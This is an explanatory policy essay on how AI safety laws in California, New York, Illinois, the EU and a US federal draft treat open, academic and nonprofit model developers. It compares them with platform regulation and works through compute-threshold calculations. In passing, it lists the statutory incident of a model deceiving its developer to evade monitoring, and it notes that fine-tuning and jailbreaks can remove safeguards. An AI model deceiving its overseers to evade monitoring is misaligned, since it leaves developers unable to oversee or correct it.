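# Sparing open, academic and nonprofit developers in AI safety law: lessons from platform regulation

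## Why a safety rule can weigh most on the smallest developers

AI safety laws put duties on developers of artificial intelligence models, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents to a regulator. The largest developers are companies with revenues in the billions, but universities, charities and loose groups of volunteers also train models and give them away. A duty written for companies can take up a large part of these smaller developers' budgets or require things they have no means of doing.

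Legislators had the same problem earlier with online platforms. Laws that put duties on services carrying users' posts have to deal with both Facebook and a hobby forum that one person runs in the evenings. The best known are the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act. The EU law applies its strictest rules to very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The UK law keeps its heaviest duties for a group called Category 1, drawn from services where users see each other's posts. Both laws have already affected small and volunteer-run services, and their drafters made choices much like those AI legislators now face.

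### Who the developers are

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a Seattle nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014. Its main product is the Olmo family of language models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), along with all the training data and the checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training). On 30 November 2026 Ai2 added Olmicro, five much smaller models for researchers who want to see how abilities develop during training. In March 2026 the technology news site GeekWire put the staff at roughly 200 and named the Fund for Science and Technology, an Allen entity, as a major funder. The US National Science Foundation committed $75 million to Ai2's open models, and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $77 million. Tax filings on ProPublica's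 *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence* page show revenue of $206 million and expenses of $145 million in 2024.

EleutherAI is far smaller. It began in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI kept closed, and became a nonprofit in early 2023. It now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. It publishes training software, a suite of research models called Pythia and 8 terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain training text, described in its paper *The Common Pile v0.1*. Grants pay for much of this work. Open Philanthropy, a large US funder, recommended $2,642,273 over four years for one researcher, Nora Belrose, to study how models work internally and hire assistants. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the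 A.I. Race* (2025), foundations often ask Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, how they can know she won't "pull an OpenAI", meaning take a charity's work into a commercial company.

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus in September 2025 in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. EPFL's *Apertus* announcement lists the funding as over 10 million hours of processor time on CSCS's supercomputer, Alps, for this and related models, support from the board that oversees the two universities, and contributions from the telecoms company Swisscom. A new version followed in July 2026. By then, according to CSCS (2026), the canton of Ticino was using the model to translate sensitive government documents and a Basel news outlet was using it to prepare local political news. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said that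 Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

Open, academic and nonprofit developers differ considerably in resources. Ai2 is a nonprofit with the income of a mid-sized company, so a law that treats "nonprofit" and "small" as the same category will misclassify some developers.

### What they release, and why nobody can take it back

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. An open-source model is an open-weight model released under a free licence, with enough information published for others to study and rebuild it. Definitions differ, and EleutherAI notes that people disagree even on which licences count as open. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) points out that most models the public calls open are only open-weight, because their makers withhold the training data and often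 reveal little about it beyond its size. Ai2, EleutherAI and the Apertus team publish their data and code as well as their weights.

A model's weights are a file of numbers. Anyone who downloads the file can easily copy it and run it on their own machine with no connection to the developer. Deleting the download page stops new downloads from that page but doesn't affect existing copies. Ai2's former chief executive counted more than 33 million downloads of Ai2's models and other releases, and EleutherAI counts over 100 million downloads of its models. The developer may also be unable to withdraw permission to use a model. Apertus 1.5, for example, is released under Apache 2.0, a standard free-software licence that grants rights irrevocably.

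People also change the models they download. A downstream modifier is someone who alters another developer's model, for example by fine-tuning it, which means giving it a further, shorter round of training. Hernández-Cano and colleagues accept that fine-tuning can remove any safeguards they build in. They therefore filtered toxic and personal material out of the data before training, and did not try to prevent jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), leaving that to whoever deploys the model. Others can also transfer a released model's abilities through distillation, which means training a second model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it gains much of the same ability with less computing. The Apertus team used distillation to make 16 compact models.

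### How a rule drives a developer out

Many duties, such as reading the statute, writing a safety plan and answering a regulator's letters, take roughly as many hours for a model with a thousand users as for one with a hundred million. If this work fills two full-time posts, it occupies 0.04% of the staff at a company with 5,000 employees, 1% at Ai2 and more than an eighth at EleutherAI. The company can recover the cost through its prices, but a developer that gives its model away cannot. Grants help less than their size suggests because funders tie them to a purpose, so money for Belrose's research cannot easily pay a compliance officer. Some work does shrink with the size of the model. Running a set of tests takes less computing on a small model than on a large one, so the problem lies mainly with paperwork and legal advice.

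Other duties require control that an open developer lacks. A company that keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet can monitor how customers use the model, block an abusive one and withdraw a faulty version the same day. A legislator with such a company in mind may require developers to monitor use, correct faults after release or shut a model down on request. An open developer cannot do these things, whatever its budget. It can still perform duties that apply before release. The Apertus team ran standard safety benchmarks on its models and tested them by hand on subjects including weapons and medical disinformation, and open release did not prevent this. Open developers may also gain some control after release, since EleutherAI is working on safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

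A developer may also lack control over the people working on its own project. EleutherAI does most of its work on a public chat server and says it does not strongly differentiate between employees, volunteers and collaborators elsewhere, so it is hard to say whose acts it should answer for. Wikipedia, where volunteers do most of the moderating, faced a similar problem under platform law.

A developer may also give up without ever learning whether a law applied. Basic questions remain open, such as how much fine-tuning turns a downstream modifier into a developer with its own duties, whether a given licence qualifies as free, and which computing counts toward the total. Apertus had two advisers from Vischer, a Swiss law firm, but a doctoral student who wants to post a modified model may have only a university legal office, whose safest answer is no. The public gets nearly all the benefit of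 a free release while the person or institution releasing it carries the legal risk, so a small chance of a large penalty can be reason enough to stop. Some small British forums closed in this way when the Online Safety Act's duties came in, and the expectation that AI developers would do the same rests largely on that comparison.

Money has shaped the present state of open development more than the law has. When Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026, the board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". NSF said when it announced its grant that the cost of creating and studying powerful models has outgrown university budgets. GeekWire later reported that Farhadi and several other leading researchers had left partly because Ai2's main funder had turned towards applied uses of AI and begun funding by proposal.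 Because these budgets are already strained, new legal costs would matter more than their size suggests, but removing those costs would not enable a university to build frontier models.

### Counting training compute

Legislators who want to spare small developers have mostly reached for a measure of computing. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the number of FLOP that go into training a model, and a compute threshold is a legal line set in that unit. For language models there is a common approximation:

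FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or piece of a word. The 6 is roughly the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOP. Working backwards from the error to calculate how each parameter should change takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds 4 more. The formula fits models that use all their parameters on every token. Some newer designs activate only part of the model at a time, and for those the formula uses only the active parameters.

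The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. A short formula estimates its training compute as 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Hernández-Cano and colleagues published a figure of 6.74 × 10^24, about 7% higher. They added up the operations in each part of the network, including some that the short formula leaves out. The main run took around 6 million processor hours.

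| Line in FLOP | Where it appears | The larger Apertus model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | European Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model | about 67 times the line |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act, presumption that a model has systemic risk | about two-thirds of the line |
| 10^26 | US state laws on frontier models | about one-fifteenth of the line |

The EU's upper tier, "models with systemic risk", covers the most capable general-purpose models. US state law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Apertus, a Swiss university project, is well inside the EU's basic category and well below the US threshold, but not far from the EU's upper tier. With the same 70 billion parameters, training on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion would reach that tier's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the Apertus team has named larger models as one of its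 next steps. EleutherAI's projects are much smaller. One of its Comma models, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, used about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, just short of the EU's basic category.

Each of these figures covers only the final training run. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that a developer should count everything it uses to produce a model, including abandoned versions and the training of a stronger model for distillation, since a narrow count invites gaming. They would leave out open models and data that the developer got for free from others, as well as work purely to reduce risks to society. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, favours a narrower count. The choice could matter a great deal to a university. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort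 goes on exploration and the rest on the final model. If that held for a project like Apertus, the full count would be roughly 3.7 × 10^25, more than five times the published one, and would put the same model over the EU's upper line.

### Four views on whom to cover

Legislators and their critics divide into four broad camps. The first would cover only the largest developers, by setting a threshold in users, staff, dollars or FLOP above which a duty applies. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who held workshops on frontier AI rules in 2023, saw the attraction of a high compute threshold, because models above it cost so much to train that smaller developers are exempt automatically. US state laws add a revenue threshold, so their heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning those with a frontier model and, including affiliates, over $500 million in yearly revenue. Ai2, on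 its 2024 income, would be well below that. The second camp prefers to exempt certain kinds of body or project by name, such as universities or open-source projects, whatever their size. Its members worry less about how big a developer is than about what it can do once the weights are out. The third holds that a small developer can still build a dangerous model, and would put a proportionate duty on everyone, asking less of those with less risk or fewer resources. The fourth would regulate uses instead of models, so that the duty falls on the hospital or bank that uses a model and not on someone who only publishes weights.

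## The case for covering only the largest developers

Supporters of covering only the largest developers point out how few there are. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that five to ten American firms build the most advanced systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. If the gravest dangers come from those systems, and only a handful of firms can pay for them, a legislator can set the threshold just below those firms and write rules they can afford to follow. Everyone else is exempt without having to prove anything, so a university need not show that its work is academic, and a volunteer project need not ask a lawyer whether its licence counts as free.

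A training run at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would take roughly 89 million processor hours on the machines used for Apertus, the Swiss university model, compared with about 6 million for Apertus itself. At two dollars an hour, the larger run would cost $178 million, most of what Ai2 took in during 2024. That cost falls over time as newer chips do the same arithmetic for less, but for now a developer that reaches 10^26 FLOP has either a great deal of money or access to somebody else's supercomputer.

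A high threshold for coverage also saves the regulator's time. Few officials understand how companies train these models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan want those who do to focus on the firms at the frontier.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, go further than most who hold this view. They would have a law apply based on a feature of the company rather than the model, an approach they call entity-based regulation. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is an illustration, and they say legislators could change it or count only spending on computing.

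Much of Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is about administration. A compute threshold needs a definition of training compute, which gets harder to write as methods change. A legislator would have to decide whether to count the computing used when one model generates training text for another, and whether to count a failed run if the team restarts from an earlier checkpoint. If a model goes on learning after release, the law would have to say whether all the computing that runs it counts as training. It would also have to say whether a model trained below the threshold is covered when the company used a model above the threshold to help invent its more efficient design. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a legislator could settle each of these questions, but they worry that states will settle them differently, so that the same model is covered in one state but not in another. They also worry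 that companies will arrange their training to stay just below the threshold. Regulators would then have to audit the training itself to catch them. The dispute over counting abandoned versions, which could put Apertus over the EU's upper threshold, is a small example of this problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that training compute still tracks what a model can do.

Rules that apply to a model on its release do not address dangers that do not come from any one model. A company may guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. An employee may sabotage the systems that monitor for unsafe behaviour, or the board may quietly abolish an internal check. A company may also have a highly capable model without knowledge of pathogens and a weaker model with it, and the danger may lie in someone using the two together.

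Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks and drug makers. American law regulates drugs mainly product by product, which works because a pill already on the pharmacy shelf rarely becomes more dangerous through anything its maker does next. But a failure inside a bank can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight, so regulators supervise the bank as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier AI company is more like the bank. The comparison works well for a company that runs its models on its own computers and alters them every few weeks, but less well for an open-weight release, because a downloaded file, like the pill, is beyond its maker's control.

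An entity-based law would also avoid the question of what counts as a new model, which matters because developers constantly fine-tune and combine old ones. A covered company could instead report at fixed intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in the models it was training or running.

As a halfway step, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a law could cover companies with a model above some threshold but regulate each company's conduct as a whole. American state legislators have done roughly this. A company with billions in revenue whose models all stay at or below 10^26 FLOP has no duties under the state laws, but the $1 billion spending test would cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that regulating the largest firms would not be enough if highly dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for the other firms.

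### What the state legislators wanted

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill than the state's present law. Written by State Senator Scott Wiener, it covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly on the grounds that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, a narrower bill about disclosure, which Newsom signed that September. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the bill's findings, in which the legislature says it aims to watch the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The legislature also acknowledges that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation.

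The $500 million revenue threshold in SB 53 came out of bargaining. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing days before the bill passed, Wiener's side made concessions to opponents by raising the threshold from $100 million. They also dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and gave frontier developers below the threshold a lighter reporting requirement. The committee explained that the heavier duties would fall on the better-resourced companies while every frontier developer kept some basic ones. The legislators therefore only partly adopted the view that the law should cover only the largest developers. Anthropic supported the bill, and two industry groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed it.

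New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had a different complaint about the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. When she signed it in December 2025, she objected in a memorandum that it put broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes them as bringing New York into line with California.

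### How platform law drew its lines

Germany's parliament drew a line of this kind in 2017 in the Network Enforcement Act, usually called the NetzDG. The Act required covered social networks to give users a way to complain about posts that broke any of a list of criminal provisions, such as the one on incitement to hatred. Networks had to take down manifestly unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint and decide most other cases within seven days. Those that received more than 100 complaints in a year also had to publish a report every six months. Companies could be fined up to €50 million.

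Parliament applied these duties only to for-profit networks with at least two million registered users in Germany, about 2.4% of the population. The government expected to reach about ten networks. The Act did not cover Wikipedia, whatever its size, because it is not run for profit. Smaller commercial networks still had to name someone in Germany who could accept official papers on their behalf. A network with three million users had the same duties as the largest ones. The Federal Office of Justice, which enforced the Act, fined Facebook €2 million in 2019 for leaving many complaints out of its report. Germany repealed most of the Act in May 2024, once the Digital Services Act covered the same matters.

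The EU's Digital Services Act imposes duties in tiers, each adding to the one below. The lowest tier that matters for a forum covers every host, meaning any service that stores content for its users. A host must publish a contact point, explain in its terms how it moderates, act on notices of illegal content and give users reasons when it removes their posts. It must also alert the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The next tier covers online platforms, which store users' posts and also spread them to the public. Platforms must also run an internal appeals system, take part in out-of-court dispute settlement, give priority to notices from approved bodies known as trusted flaggers, label advertising and protect children.

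Micro and small enterprises are free of nearly all the duties on that second step, and of the yearly report on moderation. In EU law a small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and either a yearly turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €10 million. The relief has limits:

- It does not touch the duties of a host. One person running a hobby forum must still handle notices and give reasons.
- A small platform must still tell the regulator how many users it has, if the regulator asks.
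- An enterprise that outgrows the definition keeps the relief for twelve months, then loses it.
- The relief ends at once if the European Commission designates the service as a very large online platform.

The test is based on staff and money, so it can be a poor measure of influence. A platform with 40 employees, modest income and 30 million users gets the relief, while a games company with 60 employees and a fan forum may not.

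The top tier covers very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users, or around a tenth of the EU's population. The heaviest duties begin four months after the Commission designates a platform. The platform must assess yearly how its service could harm society, for example by spreading illegal content or distorting elections, and reduce those risks. It must also pay for a yearly independent audit, keep a public archive of its advertisements, give approved researchers access to data and contribute to the cost of supervision. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

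The first designations under the EU's Digital Services Act, in April 2023, covered 17 platforms, including Wikipedia, and two search engines. German legislators had left Wikipedia out of their law because it is a nonprofit, but the EU put it in the top tier because of the size of its audience. AI legislators face a similar choice between setting thresholds in FLOP and in dollars. A charity can pass a FLOP threshold with a donated supercomputer, but it rarely has enough money to pass a dollar threshold.

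### Where the AI laws draw theirs

SB 53 uses both units. A developer becomes a frontier developer once it has trained or started to train a model above the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages, the kinds of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A model card, which developers already publish to describe most models, satisfies this duty if it includes all seven items.

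The developer must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that. The developer must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which under the Act must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. It must not silence or punish employees who work on safety, and must tell them their rights.

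A frontier developer that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and has many more duties. It must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, protects unreleased weights and manages models that only its own staff use. It must review the framework every year and add summaries of its risk assessments to each transparency report. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule, and give employees a way to raise warnings anonymously. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers.

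New York's original RAISE Act had a single tier, based on spending on computing. According to the *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington policy group, a large developer was one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on computing to train such models. A frontier model had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing. The definition also covered a model distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. The 2026 amendment replaced all of this with California's two tiers. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

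New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. It gives a frontier developer 72 hours to report an incident. A large frontier developer must give the Department of Financial Services a disclosure statement covering its ownership and contacts, and pay a share of the costs of the office that supervises it. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also exempts academic research at the state's own colleges and universities.

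Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) described it as a standard for leading AI companies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that one chamber passes to the other, uses the same two thresholds and short transparency report as California's law. It also requires each large frontier developer to have a yearly audit by an independent third party, a requirement that California's legislators had dropped.

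In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft counts a company as a frontier developer only if it has more than $50 million in gross revenue. This matters to small developers because the state laws have no revenue floor for the lower tier.

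The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models at two levels, neither of which depends on the developer's revenue. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose, roughly, if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Its provider must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Commission presumes that the model has systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may try to rebut the presumption. Unless it succeeds, it must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover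 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Law | Lower tier | Upper tier | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP: short transparency report, incident reports in 15 days, honest statements on risk, whistleblower protection | Also over $500 million revenue: safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, regular reports on internal use | In force since January 2026 |
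| New York RAISE Act, original | None | A frontier model and over $100 million spent on computing for such models: safety protocol, incident reports | Superseded in March 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | Over 10^26 FLOP: as California, but incident reports in 72 hours and no whistleblower rules | Also over $500 million revenue: as California, plus disclosure statement and share of costs | Starts 1 January 2027 |
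| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 FLOP: as California, but incident reports in 72 hours | Also over $500 million revenue: as California, plus disclosure statement, share of costs and yearly audit | Starts 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Great American AI Act draft | Over 10^26 FLOP and $50 million revenue: transparency report, incident reports in 15 days | Much the same large developers as in the states: framework, audit by a licensed body every six months | Discussion draft, not enacted |
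| EU AI Act | Roughly over 10^23 FLOP: documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Presumed over 10^25 FLOP: evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Duties since August 2025; Commission can fine since August 2026 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws a de facto national standard because the companies they cover operate in all three states. Federal action could still undo that standard. An executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets. The federal draft would bar states for three years from specifically regulating how developers build AI models. If Congress passed it as written, developers with revenue under $50 million would be free of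 even the basic state duties.

### When someone changes another developer's model

Most people who work with open-weight models never train one from the beginning, so what matters to them is when fine-tuning brings duties.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 answer with a fraction. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than one third of the computing that went into the original. Take a doctoral student who fine-tunes the larger Apertus model, with its 70 billion parameters, on 100 million tokens of medical text. The formula of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives

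6 × (70 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^6) = 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP.

The threshold is one third of the original model's 6.74 × 10^24 operations, or about 2.25 × 10^24, which is more than 50,000 times what the student used. To reach it, the student would have to train on over five trillion tokens, a scale at which "modifier" would no longer be an accurate description. A modifier that does reach the threshold has duties only for what it changed, such as documenting the new training data.

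The threshold drops sharply if the modifier cannot find or estimate how much computing the original model took. The guidelines then set it at one third of 10^23 FLOP, or one third of 10^25 if the original has systemic risk. For a 70-billion-parameter model below the systemic tier, the threshold becomes about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which a well-equipped laboratory could reach by fine-tuning on some 80 billion tokens. Because the Apertus team published its compute, anyone who adapts its model can use far more computing before reaching the threshold.

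American state legislators count compute differently. A model's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material change that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This prevents companies from staying below the threshold by splitting training into stages. For example, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then given another 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning has a total of 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

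The rule is less clear when the original model belongs to someone else. Suppose the student modifies a company's open-weight model that was trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The modified version is still a frontier model, because the total includes the original training run. But California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has trained such a model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold in doing so. The student has used only 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, so on the ordinary reading the duties stay with the company. The engrossed Illinois text refers to someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", without the words about what that person has used. The sensible reading is the same, though the Californian wording would give a university more certainty. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine lists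 firms that only use, host, license or build applications on others' models as outside New York's law, but does not mention firms that fine-tune them.

The New York definition no longer includes distillation. The old clause applied only to developers that had already spent over $100 million on frontier training, so the original Act also excluded a small team that spent $6 million distilling a frontier model.

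### Four developers under these lines

A company with $20 billion in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP is in the upper tier of every law in the table. It can meet most of its state duties with one set of documents, since California and New York require identical frameworks and Illinois copied most of their requirements. The main differences between the states are the deadlines for reporting incidents, the filings and, from 2028, the Illinois audit.

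A start-up might raise a few billion dollars from investors, spend $200 million on a training run just over 10^26 operations and sell almost nothing. In all three states it would be a frontier developer in the lower tier, so it would have to publish the seven items and report incidents but would not need a safety framework. The original RAISE Act had only one tier and would have given the start-up full duties because of its spending on computing. The federal draft would exempt it entirely until its revenue passed $50 million. In the EU it would have the same duties as the large company. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause, its coverage would depend on whether its development budget for the year exceeded $1 billion.

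As supporters of a high threshold promise, the American laws do not affect a university consortium that trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, about the size of Apertus. The model is below the state threshold by a factor of more than 16, so this holds even without New York's academic carve-out. In the EU, the consortium is a provider of a general-purpose model. Even if it releases the model under a free licence with the required information, it still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. The model is also at 60% of the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

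The fourth developer is a nonprofit funded by grants of $40 million a year that uses donated time on a national supercomputer to train an open model with slightly more than 10^26 operations. Although it is small by any ordinary measure, SB 53 makes it a frontier developer, because the lower tier has no revenue test and the Act has no exemption for nonprofits or for open release. It must publish the transparency report, report the critical safety incidents that it discovers, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and follow the whistleblower rules. The New York and Illinois laws also cover it, since both define a "person" to include nongovernmental organisations, and under them it has 72 hours to report an incident instead of the 15 days under SB 53.

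In practice, the Californian duties are light for such a nonprofit. Ai2 and EleutherAI already publish far more about their models than the seven items the Act requires. The Act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so the nonprofit would not be fined under that section for a late report. It could be sued if it punished a safety employee for reporting a danger, and a court could order it to pay the employee's legal fees. It would have much more to do in the EU, where it would be in the systemic-risk tier, which the relief for open-source models does not cover. The federal draft would exempt it, but not a body like Ai2, whose 2024 revenue of $206 million is four times the draft's revenue threshold.

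### Is revenue the right yardstick?

A common objection to the American upper tier is that company-wide revenue is a poor measure of AI activity. SB 53 counts all the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, including revenue unrelated to AI. A retail group with $600 million in sales and a small research team would be a large frontier developer if it trained one model using more than 10^26 operations. A start-up that works only on AI and has billions from investors but little revenue would not be one, even if it trained the same model.

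Supporters of the revenue line reply that it applies only to developers already above the compute threshold, so the retailer would be covered only if it had spent a very large sum on a training run. Revenue then shows whether the developer can afford the heavier paperwork, and grocery sales serve that purpose as well as chatbot sales. SB 53 reflects this reasoning by directing the state's Department of Technology to advise every year on keeping the upper tier aimed at "well-resourced" frontier developers. Counting affiliates' revenue also blocks the easiest way around the line, which is for a rich parent company to place its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales.

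Revenue is also easy to check. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify this. Last year's revenue does well on both. A spending test like Ball and Ramakrishnan's measures AI activity more directly, but someone has to decide which salaries, chips and experiments count. Ball and Ramakrishnan are confident that courts could recognise attempts to split the spending among subsidiaries, as they already do in banking and labour law, and that any such attempt would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

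The reply answers the objection about the retailer but not the one about the start-up. Because investment doesn't count as revenue, a company can hold billions in cash and train a model that matches the leaders' without owing a safety framework in any American state. New York's legislators had covered that case with a $100 million test for computing costs, but they dropped it to match California. Restoring the test could burden the grant-funded nonprofit, which may have used computing worth more than $100 million. If a national laboratory donated the machine time, it would be unclear whether the nonprofit had "spent" that sum.

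## The case for exempting open, academic and nonprofit work by name

Raising the threshold would exempt a grant-funded nonprofit that trains on donated supercomputer time, but it would also exempt every company with a model of the same size. Some people would instead keep the current threshold and list in the law the kinds of organization or project that are exempt. They argue that any size threshold will eventually cover a public-interest project that is popular or needs a lot of computing, because the number of users or FLOP does not indicate a project's purpose.

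The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, argues that platform law should include an explicit exemption for public-interest sites. On 10 July 2026 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, told the foundation that Wikipedia was not at present a Category 1 service under the Online Safety Act. But it has put Wikipedia on a watch list of services that it may move into Category 1 later. In *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 designation under the UK Online Safety Act*, Bradley-Schmieg (2026), one of the foundation's lawyers, welcomed the decision but noted that it rests on "a novel reading of the law". The rules define Category 1 by number of users and by features such as a content recommender, and Bradley-Schmieg objects that neither measures risk to the public. The foundation wants "a more formal and permanent exemption", which would not depend on how a regulator reads the rules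 from one year to the next.

When the High Court dismissed the Wikimedia Foundation's challenge to the rules in August 2025, the judge warned that the government might have to consider amending them or exempting categories of service if the regime significantly impeded Wikipedia's work. The Online Safety Act already exempts some services by kind, including those run by public bodies and some run by schools and childcare providers.

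Another argument for exempting open-source developers is that a duty to describe a model to a regulator would mostly make Ai2, EleutherAI or the Apertus team repeat what they already publish. This is a good argument for exempting them from paperwork, but a weaker one for exempting them from testing their models for dangerous abilities, because publishing a model lets other people test it without ensuring that anyone will.

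### The EU Copyright Directive

The clearest named exemption in platform law is in the EU's Copyright Directive of 2019. Before it, a service was generally not liable for infringing uploads that it did not know about, provided it removed them once it did. Article 17 took that protection away from "online content-sharing service providers", a class that includes YouTube. If a user uploads a song to one of these services, the service itself needs the owner's permission. Without permission it is liable unless it can show that it:

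- made its best efforts to get permission;
- made its best efforts to keep out works that their owners had identified to it;
- removed infringing works promptly after a notice and made its best efforts to stop them from coming back.

In April 2022 the EU's Court of Justice rejected Poland's challenge to Article 17, but accepted that services with very many uploads would need automatic filters to comply.

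Article 2(6) of the Directive limits these duties to services with a main purpose of giving the public access to a large amount of protected work that users upload, which the service "organises and promotes for profit-making purposes". It also names services that fall outside this definition, including nonprofit online encyclopedias, nonprofit educational and scientific repositories, platforms for developing and sharing open-source software, online marketplaces and private cloud storage.

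The words "such as" introduce the list, so the named services are examples. Wikimedia Commons, the image library behind Wikipedia, is not an encyclopedia, but it is also excluded because nobody runs it for profit. The clause for software platforms has no nonprofit condition, so GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, benefits even though Microsoft owns it. All of these services are still under the older copyright rule, which requires them to remove an infringing work once they learn of it.

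Article 17(6) gives a smaller concession to young companies. A service that has been available in the EU for less than three years and has a yearly turnover below €10 million must seek permission and act on notices, but does not have to keep works out in advance. If it has more than five million visitors a month, it must also stop notified works from being uploaded again. Suppose two friends start a photo-sharing site that earns €300,000 a year from advertising. After three years, the site takes on the full list of duties, even if its income has not changed. Courts must still take its size and the cost of filters into account, so it would have to do less than YouTube, but how much less is uncertain.

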